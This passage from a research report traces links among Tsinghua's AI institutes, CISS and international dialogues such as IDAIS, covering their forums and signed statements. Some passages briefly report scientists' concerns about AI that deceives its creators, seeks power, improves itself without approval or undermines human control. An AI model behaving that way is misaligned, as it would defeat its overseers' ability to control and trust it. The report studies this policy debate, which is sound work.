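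But *China-US launch AI dialogue* credits the pledge to the official meeting in Geneva. The Brookings talks and the Geneva meeting could both have contributed, though no statement by an official crediting the Brookings talks was found. The two governments could also easily have agreed on this principle by themselves, because neither wants a machine to start a nuclear war.

It is also hard to credit any one expert with the incident channel, because several recommended something similar. In an article dated 3 September 2026, Xiao proposed that the two governments name emergency contact points for AI, and later that month they agreed on a channel. In June, Qi had suggested a line that officials would use only to check whether an AI failure was real and spreading, not to argue about blame. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University had already called for incident reporting and crisis communication in May.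 Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, counts 12 unofficial AI dialogues between China and the West, according to ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*.

The influence of unofficial talks is also hard to prove. R. David Edelman, who has taken part in the Brookings dialogue for seven years, said one advantage of such talks is that governments have "total deniability". An official who picks up an idea there has no reason to say where it came from. Edelman, a former official, also said that people in government rarely have time to study such questions in depth and rely on outsiders to do it. This is plausible and gives a reason to expect some influence, but it is not evidence that the talks have had any.

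The Geneva meeting is evidence against the stronger claims. CISS and Brookings had held nine rounds by then, yet the two governments arrived without an agreed agenda. The new official talks may be even further removed from the think tanks' usual contacts, because they began under a trade mechanism led by Bessent and He, while the dialogue's experts mostly work on security. CISS does have some access to the government, since it does research for the foreign, science and finance ministries. But Xiao complained in September that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the talks, which would be surprising if CISS's proposals had already become official policy.

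The dialogue has probably helped by giving both governments tested ideas and people who know each other, but there is no good evidence that it caused any particular agreement. Its work on definitions may be the most useful part. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he described the agreement as covering only "major" operations. The two governments would have to settle which decisions it covers, and what counts as human involvement, before either could tell whether the other was keeping to it.

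## Forums and statements that bring the institutes together

Zhang, Yao, Fu and Xue have all spoken at the same forum and signed the same statements about severe AI risks. These are the closest public links between the people around AIR, I-AIIG and CISS. AIR itself has taken part much less than its founder. It supported I-AIIG's annual forum in at least two years, but no shared event was found that AIR organised or co-hosted.

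### I-AIIG's annual forum

I-AIIG held its first International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum on 18 and 19 December 2020, with the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) as its international partner. Zhang spoke as dean of AIR, which was less than three weeks old. The other speakers from Tsinghua included Xue, Yao and Fu, whom Tsinghua University (2020) introduced as I-AIIG's honorary dean. This is the only edition of the forum at which all four are known to have spoken. According to I-AIIG, the forum led to a white paper published during the 2021 G20 summit.

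Zhang was also due to take part in the next forum, in December 2021. Tsinghua University's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2021* (2021) lists him among the experts as both dean of AIR and an academic member of I-AIIG. In its report on the opening day, Tsinghua University (2021) mentions a video address by Yao and a speech by Xue but nothing by Zhang. He could have spoken in one of the seven smaller sessions.

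AIR took part as an institute in 2022, when I-AIIG organised the forum online. *About the Forum* (2022) lists 19 supporting partners, including AIR, CISS and several UN agencies. The forum moved to Hong Kong in 2023, and HKUST listed 15 supporting bodies, again including AIR and CISS. Neither organiser explained what the supporters did.

CISS's deputy director, Chen Qi, joined a panel in 2023 on how governments could make the most advanced AI safer, according to HKUST's *Schedule* (2023). Xiao Qian chaired another session for I-AIIG. HKUST's *Speakers* (2023) lists nobody from AIR, although a session on the AI industry and its governance, with speakers from Huawei and the AI company Zhipu, would have suited it well. Zhang's only known role was on the academic committee.

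Several universities now host the forum together. Tsinghua, HKUST and the National University of Singapore hosted it in Singapore in December 2024 (I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2024 Opens*, 2024), and the University of Melbourne joined them as host in November 2025. Xue chaired the main session in Melbourne, where Stuart Russell warned that AI systems nobody fully understands could cause accidents as serious as Chernobyl (I-AIIG's *International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum 2025*).

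No speaker from AIR is known at either edition. This is weak evidence that AIR has dropped out, because the speaker lists were long. Koh and colleagues counted 53 panellists in their outcome report for Singapore, and nearly 100 experts took part in Melbourne.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings at which Chinese and Western scientists agree on statements about severe AI risks. Their founders are Yao and Zhang from Tsinghua, Russell from Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, another Turing Award winner.

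The research organisation FAR.AI, together with Russell's centre at Berkeley and the Ditchley Foundation, ran the first meeting, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). Two people who helped develop the meeting, Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, then founded the Safe AI Forum, which now hosts the dialogues. The forum began as a FAR.AI project and became independent in the second half of 2024 (*Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*). It takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

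There have been five meetings, each with its own statement:

- Oxford, October 2023. The scientists met at Ditchley Park, a country house. They wanted governments to register models above a certain level of capability, and AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- Beijing, March 2024. They proposed red lines for AI development. No system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power, deceive its creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.
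- Venice, September 2024. The Berggruen Institute, which also helps pay for CISS's talks with Brookings, co-hosted. The statement called AI safety a "global public good" and asked countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.
- Shanghai, July 2025. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners. The subject was AI that deceives people and escapes their control.
- London, April 2026. Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative co-hosted at the Royal Society. The scientists turned to cyberattacks and biological weapons.

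#### How the scientists agree on a statement

The scientists write the statement during the meeting. In Beijing they spent the first day discussing technical research and possible regulation, agreed on a text, and presented it to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day. In Venice they worked out the statement before presenting it to policy experts, including Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. We found no public account of who writes the first draft or how the group settles disagreements.

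Participants do not have to sign the statements, and only some did in Oxford, according to Tsinghua AIR. People sign under their own names, usually with their job titles, so a signature does not commit their institute. IDAIS lists Fu without an affiliation, although Tsinghua AIR (2024) described her as head of CISS in its article on Venice.

#### Who signed

The table draws on a copy of the signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* and on FAR.AI's *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. The London column comes from IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), which names Yao and Zhang as signatories.

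| Person | Institute | Oxford 2023 | Beijing 2024 | Venice 2024 | Shanghai 2025 | London 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ya-Qin Zhang | AIR | Signed | Signed | Signed (lists differ) | Signed | Signed |
| HongJiang Zhang | AIR (visiting professor) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Not listed | Unknown |
| Xue Lan | I-AIIG | Not listed | Signed | Signed, took part remotely | Signed | Unknown |
| Fu Ying | CISS | Not listed | Signed | Signed, took part remotely | Signed | Unknown |
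| Andrew Yao | IIIS | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| He Tianxing | IIIS | Not listed | Not listed | Signed | Signed | Unknown |
| Xu Wei | IIIS | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Signed | Unknown |

Ya-Qin Zhang probably signed the IDAIS Venice statement. FAR.AI lists him as a signatory and AIR published a photograph of him in Venice, although the copied IDAIS list leaves him out.

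Zhang, Yao, Xue and Fu therefore signed the same text at three meetings in a row. This is better evidence of shared views than their committee seats, because each had to accept specific proposals, some of which would be costly for AI companies. Xiao Qian, who helps manage both I-AIIG and CISS, is not on the lists for the first four meetings, but she appears to share the concern. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, cites an April 2025 article in which Xiao called for trust between the United States and China to "address the existential risks of AI".

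The lists provide much less information about AIR as an institute. Apart from its founder, the only signatory known to have a post there is HongJiang Zhang, who signed as founding chairman of BAAI. None of AIR's full-time researchers, including its current dean, Yang Liu, appears on the first four lists.

AIR does publicise the meetings, with articles on at least four of them. Several include the full statement, although the article on Venice was a reprint. In English, AIR called the Beijing meeting a dialogue on "AI Security" (*Hinton, Bengio, Zhang Ya-Qin, and Others Sign Consensus* (2024)), another result of *anquan* meaning both "safety" and "security".

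Yao's institutes seem to be more involved in the work itself. Yao, He and Xu all signed in Shanghai. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a Safe AI Forum delegation to a safety seminar at Tsinghua's College of AI, which Yao heads. No similar visit to AIR was found.

#### The London statement

The London statement is about criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups. It predicts that even those with very few resources will gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states within a year, and that AI-assisted biological attacks will become a danger soon afterwards. It asks governments and developers to agree on capability levels at which a model must be tested before release, and to delay release where necessary. It says these rules should have legal force. It also calls on developers to give trusted defenders early access to powerful models, and on countries to require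 screening of synthetic DNA orders. It says the United States and China have a particular responsibility to coordinate these measures. Tsinghua AIR (2026) published the statement in both languages.

This is a change of emphasis from Shanghai, where the main worry was AI that undermines human control. A month before that meeting, Yao had warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people". The London statement still mentions loss of control, but as one of the later dangers the world should prepare for.

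It is hard to tell whether any of the statements have changed policy. Zhang said in 2024 that many governments, including China's, had used them as a reference when writing rules, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). He gave no example there, and as one of the founders he has a reason to think well of them. IDAIS reports that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines at the meeting in Beijing, but this does not show that they later acted on them.

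### How Xue and Zhang describe the risks

Two weeks after the Beijing meeting, on 24 March 2024, Xue and Zhang sat on the same panel at the China Development Forum, a yearly conference organised by the research centre of China's State Council. None of the three institutes hosted the panel. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helps pay for the Brookings talks, was also on it. A summary by the China Development Research Foundation, which runs the conference, lets readers compare how Xue, a policy scholar, and Zhang, an engineer, approached the same subject.

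Xue talked about why AI is hard to govern, and gave five reasons:

- Laws need long deliberation, while the technology changes quickly.
- Companies do not know what worries the government most, and the government does not know what risks the technology may bring. Sometimes both are ignorant.
- Misusing AI is cheap, but preventing misuse is expensive.
- Many international organisations want a role, and their responsibilities overlap or conflict.
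- Rivalry between China and the United States gets in the way of cooperation.

Zhang expected AI systems to move from phones and computers into robots and living things, and to become able to plan and to improve themselves. False information and language models' mistakes would then cause more harm, because the same models would control physical machines. He also worried about connecting large models to financial systems, power grids and the military.

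Xue and Zhang both wanted more safety research and more international cooperation. Xue also proposed flexible regulation, self-regulation by companies and an end to American technology restrictions. Zhang's ideas were more like design requirements. He wanted AI-generated characters to carry labels, as advertisements do, and every robot to be registered to a person or company legally responsible for any harm it causes. He also wanted regulation to be graded according to where a model is used, and he called for red lines, citing the ones he and Xue had just signed.

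The two approaches fit together fairly well. Zhang's register could fill part of the information gap that Xue described, since regulators would know whom to ask about a robot. But the register needs a government that understands the technology well enough to decide what to register, and Xue argued that governments often do not. Xue said less than Zhang about which harms governance should prevent.

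In an interview published in July 2026 by *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, and translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue divided the risks of AI into misuse, loss of control and the wider effects on society. He called loss of control "the most concerning one". He was particularly worried that AI could start to improve itself without human engineers, because nobody would then know how capable it might become, and he said humans must keep ultimate control.

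This sounds much closer to the scientists' view than his remarks in 2024 did. Xue may have chosen a different subject for a different audience rather than changed his mind, since he had already signed a statement against self-improving AI before the 2024 panel. The audience could also explain why he praised China's leadership at length and said there was "little reason to expect more" from the United States, three months after telling an American panel that the two countries should work together on safety.

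No comparable personal statement by Zhang from 2025 or 2026 was found, so the statements he has signed are the best guide to his current views. The Shanghai statement says some AI systems already have both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control, which goes beyond the mistakes he described in 2024. The London statement returns to power grids and financial markets, but the threat it describes is people using AI to attack them. Both are group texts, so it is impossible to tell which parts Zhang wrote or cared about most.

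### The Shanghai events of July 2026

Many of the same people gathered again at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Two events on 18 July 2026 involved I-AIIG, and one of them also involved CISS.

CnAISDA, China's AI safety network, organised a closed-door dialogue on advanced AI and critical infrastructure. CISS, IIIS, I-AIIG and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies, a state think tank, co-hosted it. AIR was not a co-host. According to I-AIIG, more than 70 people attended, including delegates from Britain, the United States, India and other countries, as well as science officials from foreign embassies in China.

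Yao opened the dialogue by naming three risks: misuse, loss of control over AI that works for long periods, and "cognitive erosion", presumably the weakening of people's own thinking. He argued that countries could build trust through open methods and tests that others can repeat. Xue spoke about measuring countries' AI capacity, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organisation's safety work is. No joint statement was reported.

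I-AIIG's account of the dialogue lists Dong Ting as one of its two reviewers. This is probably the CISS fellow who worked on the glossary with Brookings. If so, reviewing a news item for I-AIIG is a small sign of everyday cooperation between the two institutes.

I-AIIG's own forum that day was larger and more public, with over 300 people attending in person. I-AIIG organised it with the International AI Governance Association and the United Nations University hub on its campus, and supporters included UNDP, UNICEF and UNESCO offices. Xiao moderated the opening and a discussion that included Forrest, but she did so as vice dean of I-AIIG. I-AIIG named neither CISS nor AIR among the organisers and supporters.

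The forum produced several documents besides the index of national AI capacity that Xue presented. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's public policy school, launched a framework for governing AI agents, which covers how to assess their abilities, classify the threats and choose a policy response. The governance association and a Chinese vehicle-testing company launched a safety rating programme for AI in cars.

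AIR's absence is more noticeable in the car programme because autonomous driving was one of AIR's first fields. A later panel on governing connected vehicles had panellists from Huawei, the vehicle-testing company and other parts of Tsinghua. If AIR and I-AIIG worked together regularly, AIR's engineers could easily have contributed to the panel.

### The Qingzhi AI safety hub

Tsinghua also launched an AI safety body that month, the Qingzhi AI safety hub (清智人工智能安全枢纽). The university's news index, dated 21 July 2026, lists a report on the hub's launch ceremony and an accompanying international academic symposium (Tsinghua University (2026)). The word *anquan* in the hub's name can mean either "safety" or "security", so its work may also cover security.

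The text of the university's report was not found, nor was any other account of who runs the hub, who funds it or what research it will do, so it is unknown whether AIR, I-AIIG or CISS takes part. The hub could plausibly be based at IIIS or the College of AI, because Yao's colleagues there already develop safety tests, but this is a guess. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao also heads, has a similar name, but that is not evidence either way, since "Qi" and "Qing" are different characters.
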